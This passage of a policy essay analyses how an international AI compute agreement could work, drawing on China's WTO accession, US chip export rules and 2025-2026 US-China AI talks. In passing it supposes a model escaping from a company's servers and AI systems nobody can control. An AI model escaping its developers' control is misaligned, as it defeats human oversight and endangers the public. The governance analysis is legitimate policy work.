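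Section 16 allowed provisional limits only in urgent cases, and the days they were in force counted towards the length of the final measure. An AI agreement would have to make provisional limits routine, because the hidden site in the example can perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, nearly a complete run at the cap, but only about 7 × 10^24 in five days.

Acting first also means acting on weaker evidence. Even at the 0.1% daily false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues reached in simulation, 1,000 monitored sites would produce about one false alarm a day. If each alarm stopped chip sales, the agreement would soon collapse. A single alarm should lead to a question and a visit, and a provisional measure should also require independent evidence, such as a refusal to answer or missing network records.

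The other protection is to choose provisional measures that can be reversed. A supplier can deliver delayed chips later, an operator can restart a site after an inspection, and a developer can release a model a few weeks late. But if A suspends its own cap and trains a larger model, it can't undo the training if B turns out to be innocent, and B may respond by doing the same. The outline therefore lets A pause sales on the first day but makes it wait for a staff finding before exceeding the cap.

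These measures would not help after a model leaks. A safeguard could stop chip sales to a state that let thieves copy a dangerous model, but everyone would still be exposed to it. The agreement would have to set security standards for model weights in advance and require any party that has a leak to warn the others quickly so that they can prepare.

### What inspectors may see

Inspectors who can check an AI developer thoroughly can also learn its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state a right to protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance. This protection works less well for AI, because the code and weights are often what the inspectors need to check.

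For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the If Anyone Builds It draft requires a state to give the agency all the training code in advance, allow supervised access to the data, and provide copies of the model on request. But copies held by an international agency would attract thieves, and a theft could not be undone. The division below is more cautious.

| Material | Inspectors | Other parties | Public |
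|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Full register | Full register | National totals |
| Compute used in each large run | Full records | Total for each run | Whether the party kept to the cap |
| Training code and data | Supervised access at the developer's site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model weights | Tests at the developer's site, with no copies | Nothing | Nothing |
| A data centre's customers | Code numbers, with names only after an alarm | Nothing | Nothing |
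| Test results | Everything | A summary | Whether the model crossed the danger level |

Inspectors also take knowledge with them when they leave. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service, and says this makes it hard to keep the right skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty, and AI companies would also want to hire inspectors who had seen their rivals' code. Longer contracts and a waiting period before such jobs would help with both problems.

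The staff could announce that a run exceeded the cap, but secrecy would prevent them from publishing the logs that show it, so the accused state could deny the violation. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and then gives all parties enough to judge the finding. An accused state would object that this reveals its secrets before anyone has heard its defence. A small panel of experts from neutral countries, with access to the full records, could check the finding before the agency shares that information.

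Evidence of how well a state cooperated with inspectors needs no such protection. Reports of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave, and they go to every member. An AI review body could publish the same kind of assessment each year, because disclosing how long a state delayed inspectors reveals none of its secrets.

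## Would unequal parties accept such terms for AI?

China accepted a review and a safeguard that applied to no other WTO member because it wanted to join and the members who asked for them controlled its entry. A state would need a similar reason to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

### Why China said yes

In the 1990s China already sold goods to the United States at ordinary tariff rates, but Congress could end them in any year. Pierce and Schott calculated that the average tariff would have risen from 4% to 37% if it had. Granting China permanent normal trading terms removed that threat, and the United States gave up little by doing so. President Clinton told an audience in March 2000 that, economically, the deal was "the equivalent of a one-way street", because China had to open its market while the United States only kept its own as open as before. The House approved the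 permanent terms two months later by 237 votes to 197.

Some of China's leaders also wanted the pressure. Premier Zhu Rongji was trying to make state companies and banks more efficient, and he expected foreign competition to help. He took a generous offer to Washington in April 1999. Clinton turned it down, and US officials published a list of the concessions, which exposed Zhu to criticism at home. The two governments signed a deal that November. A leader who uses foreign demands to push reform has to convince people at home that the deal is a good bargain, and the other side can make that harder by boasting about what it won.

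The reward was also durable. Once China joined, WTO rules barred other members from returning it to worse terms at will. The United States did so anyway with its 2018 tariffs, but by then China had enjoyed more than sixteen years of fairly secure access.

### Which applicants got easier terms

Pelc found that middle-income entrants got stricter terms than richer or poorer ones. In 2002 members formalised some of their leniency towards the poorest in a decision that asked them to show restraint towards the least developed applicants.

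Pelc had data on many products but only eighteen countries, so the finding about income rests on a small sample. Applying the pattern to AI is an inference, but if it held, suppliers would demand little from states with hardly any chips and from rich allies. They would demand most from the states in between, which are building large data centres but can't make the chips for them.

### What an AI club could offer

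Countries that lead in AI could offer four things to a state that joins an agreement. The judgements in the table are inferences from how each offer works.

| Reward | Can the supplier take it back? | What the state could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Only future deliveries; installed chips keep running | Older or Chinese chips, smuggled chips, rented compute |
| Cloud access | Yes, almost at once | Another provider |
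| Online access to the best models | Yes, almost at once | Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Safety knowledge | No | Published research |

Market access gives more leverage than any of these. An importing country grants it continuously and can withdraw it, and China had no substitute for the American market. A state that has already received its chips can keep them even if it breaks its promises.

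Cloud access is the easiest to cut off, which makes it the strongest lever and also the hardest to accept. A government that ran its hospitals and tax office on a foreign cloud would have to worry about every quarrel with the supplier, even those unrelated to AI. The supply of alternatives is also growing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI.

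Safety knowledge is a poor bargaining chip because the club would hurt itself by withholding it. If a developer outside the agreement loses control of a model, members are also at risk.

### Chip access as a bargaining tool

In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace" in *Lawfare*, but no government adopted the plan. The name echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's plan, member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use export controls on chips and cloud services to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

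The Biden administration came closest with its "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips without a national limit. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else could import about 50,000 chips per country through 2027, and a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence.

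Rich allies and small buyers would have received easy terms, while countries in between would have faced the most conditions. This is much like Pelc's results, although Washington was sorting countries mainly by how far it trusted them. The doubling clause was the closest thing so far to an accession protocol for compute, since a state would have taken on extra duties in return for access.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how many governments would have signed. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". China made a similar complaint about its accession terms, but only after it had joined the WTO.

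Washington then bargained case by case. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The conditions the Commerce Department has described don't limit what the companies may train.

#### Sales to China

The United States also sold chips to its main rival. In January 2026 it eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 so that officials could approve exports individually, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

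Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If we assume a price of $30,000 per chip and ignore the cost of servers, that is about 80,000 chips. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so at the speed Parshall assumes, 80,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. In exchange, the United States got tariff revenue and business for Nvidia. Neither government has announced that China made any commitment on AI training as part of the deal.

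The policy changed again in mid-November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop buyers from evading export controls by renting computing power in third countries. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or some other countries must identify their end users.

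The United States also began to require additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it said chips were more likely to be diverted. All but Singapore are middle-income countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain the licences, and that the Commerce Department skipped the usual notice and public comment. The five governments had no working party and no protocol to negotiate, as countries joining the WTO do.

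The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed to a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

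China had other reasons to hesitate. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. Location checks are one of the cheaper ways to verify a register, but a buyer may see such a chip as a tracking device controlled by its rival.

#### Why the leverage is weaker than it looks

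The supplier's promises have been short-lived. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States announced export limits for most of the world, cancelled them, licensed sales to China, and tightened its rules again. A government would be unwise to accept twelve years of special duties in return for access that might last a year. A state that accepted AI terms would want a treaty, as China got in 2001.

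Suppliers may also hesitate to cut anyone off. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict sales to the company. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. This resembles President Bush's refusals to use the special safeguard, since in both cases a protective measure competed with other things the president wanted from China.

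### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Their first such talks under President Trump came shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the visit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

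The summit produced a little more than that. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted a November deadline for the next exchange. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

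Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the chip rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. The Chinese embassy said Xi had called for closer communication to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) notes that the embassy's account contains no specific new rules. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

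The most concrete news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Announcement | What the governments have made public | What they have not |
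|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | It would meet again by November | An agenda, or any result it must reach |
| Incident channel | They will set one up | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's remarks on television | A definition |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks on television | What "involved" and "major" mean |

None of these has a published compute threshold, a timetable for taking on duties, or a way to check compliance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both point out that "incident" is undefined. If a model escaped from a Chinese company's servers and Beijing didn't call, Washington could not show that China had broken a promise. China's promise on government purchasing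 had the same flaw because it set no date.

The incident channel could be useful anyway, because both sides want warning of an accident and neither gains much by abusing it. The military commitment is harder to assess, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software counts as "involved", and no foreign government could observe how long the officer took.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The consultant George Chen said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could build trust. This is Watson's argument for starting small, but Washington would learn little about what happens in a data centre from trusting Beijing to buy soybeans.

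### The case for and against a US-China agreement

Some critics think any limit on AI would collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a safety treaty was fanciful because a lead of a few months could be decisive and either side could quickly break out of it. He wanted the United States and its allies to secure a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for rules. This plan resembles an accession in which the applicant negotiates from a weaker position, and it assumes that the lead will be large and that China will accept the result.

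US officials have taken a less dramatic position, which amounts to holding talks but signing few agreements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told a regional meeting in November that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but accepted that its harms needed careful management. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

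China mostly carried out the explicit, checkable promises in its protocol, such as tariff cuts, though critics who expect it to cheat can cite its late subsidy reports and its informal pressure on foreign companies. It got most of its advantage from what the text left vague. This suggests that a vague AI agreement with China would be more dangerous than a strict one that inspectors could check. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too, because the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and keeps blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

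Supporters of an agreement argue that the two countries share some dangers, including AI systems that nobody can control and terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and that each would accept limits, even without goodwill, if it could check the other. MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest version of such an agreement. In July 2025, a group of Western and Chinese scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for red lines that governments could verify. The long-term prospects for cooperation are promising, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026).

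The critics' objection is strongest against caps on training, where detecting a violation may take longer than a breakout. It is much weaker against requirements to notify other parties of accidents or declare large data centres. A government could reasonably reject a cap and accept the other measures, though people often argue about them publicly as a single question.

#### China's objection to exclusive groups

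In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed forming "exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI development. It also condemned technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, clearly meaning chip controls. It was objecting to the kind of club Chips for Peace would be with China outside it.

China has an interest in saying this, because it would lose most from such a club. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese commentators argue that more curbs will only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. The shortage of H200 orders is consistent with that, though it isn't evidence of how good the Chinese chips are.

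#### States with little compute

A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that most countries (118, mainly in the Global South) belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives. A 2025 University of Oxford study found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

These countries could gain a lot from an agreement that prevented disasters, and few of them would ever reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. They object to having no vote on the cap. A limit that doesn't affect a poor country today could stop it from developing its own models in ten years, when the equipment is cheaper. WTO applicants at least negotiated their terms and could walk away. A country that depends on imported chips can have new conditions imposed on it overnight, as Malaysia and Brazil found in November.

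### Where accession terms would fit

Accession terms are a poor fit for the relationship between the United States and China. China wanted to join the WTO, and the existing members could keep it waiting for fifteen years with little harm to themselves. Neither country can do that to the other in AI. The United States makes better chips, but China supplies rare earths that American industry needs, and it already trains strong models. Neither would accept a review that covered only itself. China would also remember that the unequal terms of its WTO accession lasted past the dates when it believed they would end.

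The two parties could still use some accession mechanisms, such as a freeze on listed activities or a review by neutral staff, as long as the duties applied to both. They might also accept small inequalities. For instance, the party behind in AI might get a looser cap for a fixed period in return for earlier inspections.

Accession terms fit much better where one state has chips and another needs them. The buyer gains something concrete, and the supplier can make each delivery depend on the buyer meeting a duty. Suppose a state orders 60,000 chips in twelve quarterly deliveries of 5,000, and inspectors confirm before each one that the earlier chips are at their declared sites. If the buyer breached the terms after the first delivery, it would lose the remaining 55,000 chips. After the eleventh, it would lose only 5,000 and would already have 55,000 to misuse.

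The supplier therefore loses its leverage as it delivers the chips. Promising to supply replacements would restore some of it, because a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new chips. Duties that matter after the last delivery would need another incentive, such as continued access to models or cloud services.

The buyer should also get protections that China's protocol mostly lacked. The supplier could promise a fixed quantity of chips, give notice before changing the rules, and let a neutral panel decide within weeks whether a suspension was justified. Every special duty should have an end date that applies to the whole clause. The supplier would dislike these limits, but without them the buyer could lose its chips at any time and would have less to lose by cheating.

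Such terms would hold only if the main suppliers agreed on them. If the United States demanded inspections and China sold chips or gave away models without requiring them, many states would choose the Chinese offer. That would weaken the rules, though it would also give small states the bargaining power that WTO applicants lacked. For now, shortages of good Chinese chips probably limit this competition more than any policy does.

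Washington and Beijing could prevent it by setting common conditions for their customers. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the 1960s, when neither could impose terms on the other but they worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its one-sided inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no date. States asked to accept chip inspections on similar terms would have good reason to insist on a date.
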